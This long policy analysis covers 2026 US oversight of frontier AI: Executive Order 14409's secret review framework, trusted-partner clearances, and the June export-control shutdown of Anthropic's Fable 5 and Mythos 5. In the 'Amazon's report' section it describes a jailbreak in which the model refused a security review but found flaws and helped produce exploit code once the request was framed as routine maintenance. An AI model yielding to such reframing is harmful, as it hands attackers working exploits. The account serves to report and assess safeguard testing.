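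Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, told Axios that this is what happens when the government regulates by contract. The agency that negotiates a contract in effect makes policy for the whole administration, and others then look for exceptions. By late April the White House was drafting an exception, which a source described as a way to "save face and bring em back in", according to Axios' *Scoop: White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026).

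Hegseth remained critical of Anthropic, telling Congress on 30 April that an "ideological lunatic" ran the company. Months later, Lutnick said Anthropic had "gotten religion" and settled its differences with the administration, but Michael replied that the Pentagon's ban still stood, as Deccan Chronicle reported in *Pentagon Says Its Anthropic Ban Is On, Despite Lutnick Remarks*.

### Who should choose the defenders

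In April Anthropic largely decided which companies could use the best available tool to search their software for security flaws before attackers had anything like it. Its safety policy did not require it to hold the model back, according to *Overview: Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a summary of the company's test report, so restricting access and choosing the members were both matters of judgment.

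There is a good case for leaving that judgment to the developer, at least at first. Anthropic knew the model's abilities and could act immediately, while the government was still discussing safeguards for its own use of the model ten days after the announcement.

The government also had its own interests. It objected to admitting more defenders partly because they might slow down its own access. The NSA protects American networks but also breaks into foreign ones, and unfixed flaws help it do so. The administration had also just tried to ban one AI company, for reasons a judge later found retaliatory, so it might not have drawn up an impartial list.

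But Anthropic had interests too. It later warned investors that its deals with four of the launch partners, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom, could attract antitrust scrutiny. These companies are also obvious choices on security grounds, because their products are so widely used. But outsiders have to trust that Anthropic chose members on those grounds, especially the 40 or so it did not name.

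JPMorganChase was the only bank on the public list. In its April announcement, Anthropic told open-source maintainers how to apply for access but did not say how a rival bank or a water company could. If an excluded utility was attacked, neither voters nor a legislature could hold Anthropic responsible.

The White House's intervention made the choice less private but did not solve this problem. The public learned of the intervention from press reports and an anonymous official's remarks. The White House published no reasons, and Anthropic and the 70 waiting organisations had no procedure for responding.

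The developer's claim to decide who gets access seems strongest for makers of widely used software, because almost any sensible person would choose similar organizations and everyone gets the fixes. It is weaker for banks, utilities and governments, because the advantage mostly stays with whoever gets access. Anthropic suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and the public sector, might eventually take over this work.

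Such a body would have to be ready before the next model of this kind appeared. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. If the body took six months to agree on a list, defenders could lose their whole head start.

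## The June 2026 executive order and the unpublished review framework

On 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It asks developers to let the government examine their most capable models before other organisations get access. Two months later, officials finished a detailed framework for these reviews, but they have refused to publish it. The three-page order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is therefore still the best public guide to how the review should work.

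The administration argues that the order can improve security without holding back the industry. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists stronger cybersecurity, safer infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI as goals. In the order, Trump rejected "overly burdensome regulation" but accepted that advanced AI raises new national security questions.

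### The draft Trump refused to sign

Trump had planned to sign a similar order on 21 May. He decided not to because he feared it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). That draft reportedly gave the government 90 days with each model, while the final order gives it up to 30 days.

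David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's "AI czar" until March, reportedly helped persuade him to wait. Sacks dropped his opposition after officials shortened the review, according to press reports cited in the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

The rest of the text seems to have changed little. An assessment in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the shorter review the only major difference and "a very small" concession. The change probably mattered more than that to developers. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and had released newer models by early June, so a 90-day review could have outlasted a model's time as the company's best.

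### Which models are covered

The order asks developers to submit any model that qualifies as a "covered frontier model". Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities" and to choose the score at which a model is covered. The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House.

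Under Biden's reporting rule, a developer could tell whether it had to report by counting the arithmetic operations in a training run, but with a secret test it has to ask the government.

Trump's definition is also narrower. Biden's three examples of dangerous tasks included escaping human control and helping non-experts build biological weapons, but the 2026 definition depends only on hacking ability. It would not cover a model that could teach a novice to grow a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking.

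The NSA is the obvious agency to judge models' hacking ability because it hacks foreign networks itself, but that work also gives it an interest in the models it judges. The Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, had been examining models under voluntary agreements, but Trump did not mention it in the order. The department has only a consulting role, through NIST.

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, doubts that the other two lead agencies can do the job. It argues that the Treasury understands threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead the whole government's response. CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director since Trump returned to office, and the White House has proposed cutting its budget by a further $700 million.

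### Thirty days, then trusted partners

The order describes three things a developer can do under the voluntary framework:

1. ask the government whether a model in development is covered;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
3. work with the government to choose "trusted partners" that will get the model early.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days come before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", though people often describe them as a review before public release. The order does not define trusted partners or limit how long they can have the model before anyone else. If a developer finished a model on 1 September, the government could have it until 1 October, and a group of banks and utilities could then use it for months before the public did.

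Just Security warns that a model might never leave this circle. That seems unlikely for most models, because developers need to sell widely to pay for training. But the 30-day limit covers only the government's period of access, not the total delay.

The government's role in choosing customers is the biggest change from the 2024 testing agreements, which gave it early access to models but no say over who else could use them. In the spring, Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing largely by itself, and the White House objected informally when the company wanted to add more. The order gives officials a recognised role in such decisions.

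### The clearinghouse

Trump also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days, with companies taking part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is supposed to stop groups from scanning the same code, check the flaws they find, and decide which fixes should come first. This addresses a problem, because Project Glasswing had found flaws much faster than maintainers could fix them.

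The White House announced the clearinghouse, called GOLD EAGLE, on 14 July, but did not name the participating companies or publish their terms. A senior official said the clearinghouse relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some legal risks when they share information about threats. The act was due to expire on 30 September. The official said that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged", as quoted in *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a brief from Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing to obtain the framework. By 1 September, the date of the brief, the Senate had passed a funding bill that would extend the act to 11 December, and the House had included a ten-year extension in its version of the annual defence bill.

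Trump also told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". Glasswing's first members were mostly large technology companies, so this provision could help the organisations with the least money and the oldest software. It comes with no new funding, and Trump only asked the budget office to check whether existing grants could pay for AI tools that find software flaws.

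### The clause on licensing

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in "this section" authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. The clause therefore limits only what officials can do under section 3, which contains the testing process and the framework. Section 5 preserves every agency's existing legal powers.

Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the administration's actions "a stark contradiction" of the order. They do contradict its spirit, but the department was using a power that the order had expressly left alone, so the clause gave Anthropic no protection.

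Just Security also argues that the clause is less of a concession than it might appear. Trump cited no statute that would let him require licences, and according to the article, courts would probably have stopped him quickly if he had tried.

Developers cannot enforce the order's promises in court either, because section 5 rules out any new legal rights. If the government kept a model for 40 days, or the NSA wrongly decided that a model was covered, the developer would need another law to sue under.

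### The August framework

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework was ready by its 1 August deadline. On 4 August, White House staff went through it with selected companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those present, and *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) adds Microsoft.

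Nolan reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. The government has not published a list of participants or any signed agreements, so it is unclear how firmly the companies committed.

Public information about the framework's contents comes mostly from anonymous people who were briefed on the meetings. According to Axios, the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. "National security risks" could include much more than hacking, so officials may be able to review models that the order's definition would leave out.

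During the 30 days, developers would have to store the model in a high-security environment, keep detailed logs of who uses it and limit employees' access. Officials from several parts of the administration would share the review. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testing a nearly finished model shows more accurately what customers will get, but leaves less time to fix problems.

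Nolan takes the limit on employees to mean the developer's own staff. If that is right, the framework would cover the risk from developers using new models internally before release, which earlier proposals often missed. It would also disrupt any developer whose engineers rely on its newest model, because they would have to work without it, or with limited access to it, for up to a month.

The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is odd for a security measure, because a developer can withdraw a closed model but can't recall weights that people have already copied. Leaving out Chinese models, which make up much of the competition, has a practical explanation. A source told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about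 that." But this doesn't explain why officials wouldn't ask American developers to submit their open models.

Officials told the industry at the August meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open models, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). Some developers of open models expect the current exemption to help them catch up with the leaders, while others fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

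### How organisations get early access

On 7 August Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework, the names of the companies involved and the legal basis for the scheme. It sued on 1 September (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government soon sent 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found that they revealed very little. By mid-September, Protect Democracy had narrowed its request.

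On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index of withheld records included with the reply. The index lists the seven-page framework, dated 31 July, a May draft of the executive order, and 28 messages to AI developers naming the trusted partners that officials had cleared to use a covered model before release.

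These 28 messages are the best evidence so far of how organisations get early access. The government says the names come from confidential customer lists it received for national security purposes. So it appears that developers propose customers and officials tell them which ones they have cleared. It is still unknown how officials decide and how many customers they have turned down.

Officials sent the first message on 25 June, one day before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and the last on 17 September. They averaged one message every three days, so they were clearing partners regularly. They had started five weeks before they finished the framework, when there were no agreed rules for doing so.

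The government pointed to the draft order as the record covering its legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse. The draft reportedly includes discussion between the cyber director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. A purely voluntary scheme may not need much legal authority, but officials would need much more if they were in practice deciding who could use a private company's product.

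### The argument over secrecy

Trump required secrecy only for the testing process. In August a White House official gave a broader reason for keeping the framework private, saying the administration would not "broadcast" things "to everyone" just because they were unclassified. Protect Democracy quotes this remark in its brief as a sign that the framework was not classified.

By October the government was claiming that disclosing the framework could cause "grave damage to national security", relying partly on a legal exemption for classified information. The framework may have been classified after August, or the first official may have been speaking imprecisely. Either way, officials had already gone through it with a room of company representatives.

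The case for secrecy depends on what the government is hiding.

| Information | Reason to keep it secret | What officials could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests and the threshold | Developers could train for the tests or aim just below the threshold, and attackers could learn which skills to look for | The types of skill tested |
| The framework | The government cites national security, the 2015 information-sharing act and protection for internal advice | The steps, the time limits and who makes each decision |
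| Trusted partners | The government cites national security, the 2015 act and business confidentiality | How officials choose partners, and how many there are in each industry |
| Legal authority | The government cites protection for internal and legal advice | The laws it relies on |

Officials have a good case for keeping the tests unpublished. Developers could easily train a model for a published test, and its score would then be a weaker measure of what it can do. Detailed results could also help attackers decide which model is worth stealing and what to use it for.

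Hiding the partners' names also has some merit, because people who want an unreleased model may try to get it through an organisation that has it. Outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. But Anthropic itself had named eleven of its partners, so keeping every name secret is probably unnecessary.

It is much harder to see how an attacker could use a list of deadlines or the name of the official who makes the final decision. The exemption for internal advice is also hard to apply to a finished framework that the government has shown to outside companies.

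Officials could publish outcomes too. Britain's AI Security Institute reported how often Mythos Preview completed its simulated attacks without giving anyone the means to repeat them. CAISI used to publish some of its findings, but administration officials told it to pause public reports while they carried out the order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The government has become less open about its tests as they have become more important.

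The secrecy affects investors and smaller developers. An investor with more than 25 years in the industry told the court, in a declaration filed by Protect Democracy (2026), that they had never before had to make decisions under federal rules that almost nobody could read. "Secret regulation is not regulation as investors understand the term," the declaration reads. Smaller developers cannot prepare for a review whose terms only their larger rivals have seen.

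The framework may also affect allied governments. In a Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain also tests American models, so a developer might have to choose between what the American and British governments want. Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that the European Union declined to comment on early access and that Britain did not respond.

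### Is it licensing in practice?

Critics use the term "de facto licensing" for a system that is voluntary on paper but in practice requires developers to get official approval before releasing a model. Adam Conner, who wrote both the Lawfare analysis and the Center for American Progress article, argues that the government has built such a system step by step. The government used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and reportedly gave OpenAI a "green light" for a wider release in July.

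Some conservatives and libertarians agree with him. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that would likely be more burdensome than Biden's policy. In an analysis published by Mondaq, a law firm also expected the review to be nearly compulsory, because a developer that stayed out would risk damage to its reputation and closer national security scrutiny.

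A voluntary scheme becomes compulsory in practice if companies expect to be worse off refusing than taking part. The government can make refusal the worse option. After the export controls and the Pentagon's attempt to exclude Anthropic, every developer knows that officials are willing to use strong powers against an AI company at short notice.

Neither case shows that the government punishes companies for staying out of the review, though. The Pentagon dispute was about contract terms. The export controls came before the framework existed, and followed a report that someone could get round a model's safeguards. The Center for American Progress says the administration is "punishing companies for not complying with its requests", which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. Developers may still conclude that staying out is risky, and that could be enough to make them take part without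 an explicit threat.

There is better evidence that releases wait for approval. OpenAI had planned to offer GPT-5.6 widely but changed its plans when the government asked. The 28 messages suggest that officials kept clearing customers through the summer. Sending the government a list of customers and waiting to hear which ones are cleared is much like applying for a licence, at least for early access.

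But large developers may also want the system. Just Security argues that it lets them borrow the government's authority and keep out competitors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the order, and on the day Trump signed it, OpenAI published its own paper on governing frontier AI. One of its executives told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations. The law firm A&O Shearman soon advised companies to approach agencies "proactively" to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners.

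Companies could be joining out of fear, self-interest or both. The clearest test would come if a developer refused to submit a covered model, or released one while officials still objected. No developer appears to have done either. The Brennan Center asked in June what would happen if the 30 days ran out before the testers had finished, or if the testers and the developer disagreed about how to fix a problem. The order would let the developer release the model, but it could reasonably fear retaliation.

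On the available evidence, "de facto licensing" fairly describes how the government has handled early access to the leading closed models. It is less clear that a developer needs permission for a general release, and the term does not fit open models.

The system also lacks some of the protections of an ordinary licence, where applicants can usually read the criteria, get a written decision and appeal against it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, written after the export controls, called the result "the worst version" of licensing because officials had acted after release and without agreed thresholds. The framework could improve on that by reviewing models before release, but outsiders can't check whether it gives developers a way to challenge a decision.

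Some supporters of the order want its review to be mandatory. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argues that the order creates the structure a workable system would need but does not require anyone to take part. If Congress made the review mandatory, it could also give developers deadlines and a right of appeal, which the order does not.

The Center for American Progress accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It worries more about who benefits from decisions made in private. A president could clear the Republican National Committee for early access before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or delay a model that competes with a company in which his family has invested. There is no evidence that either has happened, but the government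 is withholding the lists of cleared partners, among other records, so outsiders cannot check.

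## The June 2026 order to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5: events and evidence

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the executive order, Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, and Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of Project Glasswing members. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The department withdrew the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Most public accounts of what happened in between come from Anthropic, unnamed officials, or people close to one side.

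### The launch

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 lacks strict protections against biological and cyber misuse, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Fable 5 had the strongest safeguards the company had ever put on a model. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on those safeguards.

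Fable 5's defences against hacking relied heavily on classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past them would reach only harmless material. This also meant that the model often refused reasonable requests.

The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking these safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. None of them found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic said at the launch that probably no developer could prevent every jailbreak. It also began keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate any that people found.

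It is unclear whether the government approved the release. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told officials about the launch several times and they had not objected. Two days later, a person close to the company went further, telling Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it (Freifeld, 2026). Both accounts come from Anthropic's side.

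Officials gave a different account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), saying that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the new executive order. One also complained that the company had released the model knowing a jailbreak was possible. The first complaint is hard to sustain, because the order was voluntary and agencies had until August to write the review process. The second is true, but it would apply to every model on the market.

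Some officials were already uneasy about who was using Mythos. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that officials had approved a list Anthropic gave them of 111 organisations that would get access. Citing the *Washington Post*, they write that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. Some reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China.

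The White House says it threatened Anthropic with export controls over this a couple of weeks before the June order. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had cut the firm off without any such threat. The *Post* reported that the National Security Agency was also pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials were therefore already considering export controls when they heard from Amazon.

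### Amazon's report

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards in the week of the launch, and Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the finding to White House officials, who encouraged him to call Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the bypass but also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models.

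Accounts differ on how the subject came up. Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy's call with the White House had already been scheduled to discuss something else. However, a person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that the company was responding to the administration's request for feedback (Cai and Haslett, 2026, *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*). Axios reported that at least five other companies, which it did not name, also called senior officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning.

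In its public statement, Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. The best outside description of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, a security expert who sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic sent her the report and asked for her view. She wrote in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by Luta Security, the company she runs, that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report.

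According to Moussouris, the researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. The model refused to review the code for security problems, but it did closely related work when they presented the request as routine maintenance. The researchers then turned its answers into test scripts through several manual steps. Moussouris called this ordinary defensive work and argued that Anthropic could not block it without making the model worse at repairing software.

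Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could also ask a model to fix someone else's software as a way to find its flaws. The risk depends on how difficult a flaw the model will find this way.

Anthropic's description of the report became less reassuring. On 12 June it said it had seen the technique used to identify a few "previously known, minor vulnerabilities". On 30 June it added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Writing such code is closer to an attack than identifying vulnerabilities, even if the exploit was simple.

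### Friday 12 June

On Friday morning Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other senior officials met to discuss the model. They then tried to reach Amodei. Two officials told Cai and Haslett they had heard he was at a wellness retreat, which an Anthropic spokesperson called "absolutely false". A person close to the company said officials first asked for Amodei at about noon and he was on the phone within 75 minutes.

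Amodei took part in three calls that day with about half a dozen senior officials, including Bessent, Cairncross and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He argued that the bypass was specific and carried much less risk than a jailbreak that removed all the safeguards. The officials had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision", Cai and Haslett report.

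An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

David Sacks, who still advises the administration, gave its version of events in a post the next day. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports his claim that a "trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had come forward with the jailbreak. The table compares the accounts of Sacks and unnamed officials with those of Anthropic and people close to it.

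| | Officials and Sacks | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| The launch | Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway | The government helped test the model and approved the release |
| The bypass | A serious hole in the barrier between Fable and Mythos | A narrow finding that other models could match |
| The evidence | The NSA had looked at it, and officials had "proof" | The government gave only verbal evidence |
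| Time allowed | Officials begged for hours | 90 minutes |
| Anthropic's answer | Amodei refused to fix the flaw or pull the model | The company did not refuse to resolve the issue |
| The order | A last resort | A misunderstanding |

Both accounts of the timing may be true. If the first call with Amodei was at around 1 p.m., officials had about four hours to plead with him before the letter arrived. But that is very little time to check a technical claim and decide whether to withdraw a product.

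The two sides' accounts of the refusal mostly describe the same conversation in different words. Amodei defended the safeguards and asked for more time, and officials who thought the danger was urgent took that as a refusal. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's initial position was that "this is not a real issue". Nothing Anthropic has said about that afternoon suggests it offered a fix or a pause.

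Anthropic's complaint about verbal evidence is fair but incomplete. By that evening the company had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, so it understood the technique but did not have the government's reasons for thinking it dangerous.

### How a ban on foreign nationals became a shutdown

Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company that it needs an export licence, without public rulemaking. He wrote that Anthropic had to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model, "including deemed export", and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times.

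A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States. The order therefore covered a French engineer in San Francisco as well as a customer in Paris. It also covered Anthropic's foreign staff and citizens of allied countries such as Britain, whose government had helped test the safeguards. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company cut off access to both models for everyone. Its other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

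The shutdown was intentional. After reading the letter, Amodei called Lutnick back and said it effectively meant taking the models offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Transformer had argued from the start that the government wanted to block Fable 5 for Americans too and was using export controls to do it. Whether export law allows this is a separate question.

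Press reports of the letter seem to disagree about whether Lutnick gave a reason. According to Freifeld, he warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both accounts may be right, because the warning closely follows the legal test for this kind of order and Lutnick apparently gave no facts to support it.

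The bypass also does not explain why he restricted Mythos 5. Amazon had got round Fable 5's safeguards, but Mythos 5 had few safeguards, and Anthropic protected it mainly by limiting who could use it. A worry about those customers would explain the restriction better. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that officials had acted partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. That report rests on one source, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised the matter when they discussed the jailbreak and the controls.

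Another official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks, according to an Axios report that Transformer quotes. Anthropic could address the earlier reasons by patching a jailbreak or dropping a customer, but it could do little to speed up the government's work.

### How access came back

Senior Anthropic engineers reached Washington by Sunday 14 June. They were due at the Commerce Department the next day, and the company also planned to meet with the CIA and the president's science adviser. By Tuesday the first talks had ended without agreement, according to Herrera and Nolan. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, a standard that many security experts say no current model can meet.

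Anthropic wanted to show that it had already dealt with the problem and was only making final adjustments. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA said the changes weren't good enough and that the company had to do more. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown went through the model's behaviour line by line with government specialists. The agency heads then approved the changes one after another.

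Lutnick eased the restrictions on 26 June in a letter to Brown. Anthropic could now give Mythos 5, without a licence, to its own foreign staff and to organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the list had more than 100 organisations, all US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed blocked. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners on the same day.

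Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government could choose who used it. Fable 5 was for the general public, so officials had to be satisfied with its safeguards before it could come back.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew all the controls, 18 days after imposing them. He wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. "Approve" was an odd word to use, because the administration had described its review of new models as voluntary four weeks earlier.

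The fullest public statement of what Anthropic agreed to is its own post of that day. Besides improving the safeguards, it promised to:

- give the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign engineers to work alongside the testers;
- tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share the new safeguards it builds in response, and show them its threat reports before publication;
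- set up teams and set aside computing power for joint research with the government;
- work with other developers on a voluntary testing standard, and with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

Some of this continued work that Anthropic had done with the government for nearly two years. The company also wrote that the rules should be set out in "strong regulation" and apply equally to its rivals. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick had mentioned a commitment on "protocols and standards and releases" but had not said what it involved. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) advised readers to look closely at the terms, since only the immediate crisis was over.

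Anthropic had strong reasons to settle. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove noted that investors would worry that the government could switch off the company's models at will.

### What the technical comparison shows

Anthropic tried to reproduce the results in Amazon's report with weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open Chinese model, all found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found. All eight models that Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far less capable than Fable 5.

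If these results are right, Amazon showed almost nothing an attacker could not already get elsewhere. Anthropic ran the comparison and had an interest in the outcome, but other developers can easily check its claim because it names the eight models, and Amazon has the original report.

A more serious limit of the comparison is that Amazon's researchers used known and planted flaws, presumably so they would know the right answers. Weaker models may find those flaws just as easily and still fall behind on harder code, where Fable 5's extra ability would matter. To measure the risk, testers would need to use the bypass on difficult targets and compare Fable 5 with other models there. Anthropic says the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level ability, but it does not describe such a test in its post. A US official told Axios that the government had done its own tests, but did not give any results.

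Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, although Anthropic did not say how many more. In July Moussouris argued on the Luta Security site that models restricted in this way are more dangerous than models with no guardrails. That seems too strong, since defenders could still use other models, but the change does make this model less useful to them.

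When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same flaws. The fix therefore achieves very little for the code in Amazon's report. It may still be useful for harder code, by stopping people from using Fable 5's greater skill with the same trick.

Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". This is a secondhand account, and it seems to conflict with the official's account of CAISI rejecting the first changes. The accounts could both be true if the testers thought the safeguards were very good but still wanted this particular hole closed. If Anthropic has reported their view correctly, the government's own experts thought highly of the safeguards that Fable 5 had when Lutnick blocked it.

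When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. He did not say what had changed since 12 June, and Fox Business reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

### Was the order proportionate?

On 14 June more than 80 security executives and experts asked Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the restrictions. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, led the effort, according to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, and the number of signatories soon passed 100. They wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They argued that taking the best models away from defenders while rivals advanced was dangerous. They also asked for an open, scientific process in future.

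The signatories know how security teams use these tools, so their view of the harm to defenders deserves weight. They are a weaker source on the bypass itself. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report when they signed, and none of them had seen the government's tests.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two ways of deciding when to control a model. A government can ask how much the model adds to what an adversary could get elsewhere, or it can control any model that has a dangerous ability. Anthropic and the security experts relied on the first approach. Hoefer thinks critics underrate the second, arguing that nobody can take an ability back once it has spread and that a government that waits for proof may act too late.

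That argument is strongest for models whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic kept Fable 5 on servers it could control and withdrew it within five hours of getting the letter. Waiting over the weekend would have risked attackers using the bypass in the meantime, but Anthropic could still have withdrawn the model afterward.

An official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because none of them surpassed Mythos. This distinction is reasonable for the underlying models, and it fits Epoch AI's finding that Mythos Preview was ahead of GPT-5.5. But it justifies blocking Fable 5 only if the bypass gave users the extra ability that set Mythos apart, and the published evidence suggests that it gave them very little of it.

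Milder measures were available. Anthropic could have sent all security-related requests to Opus 4.8 while both sides examined the report, or officials could have set a deadline of a few days for a better classifier. Officials did ask for voluntary action first, and a source familiar with the government's thinking said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Both sides seem to have missed an easy compromise that afternoon, partly because the company thought it was correcting a misunderstanding.

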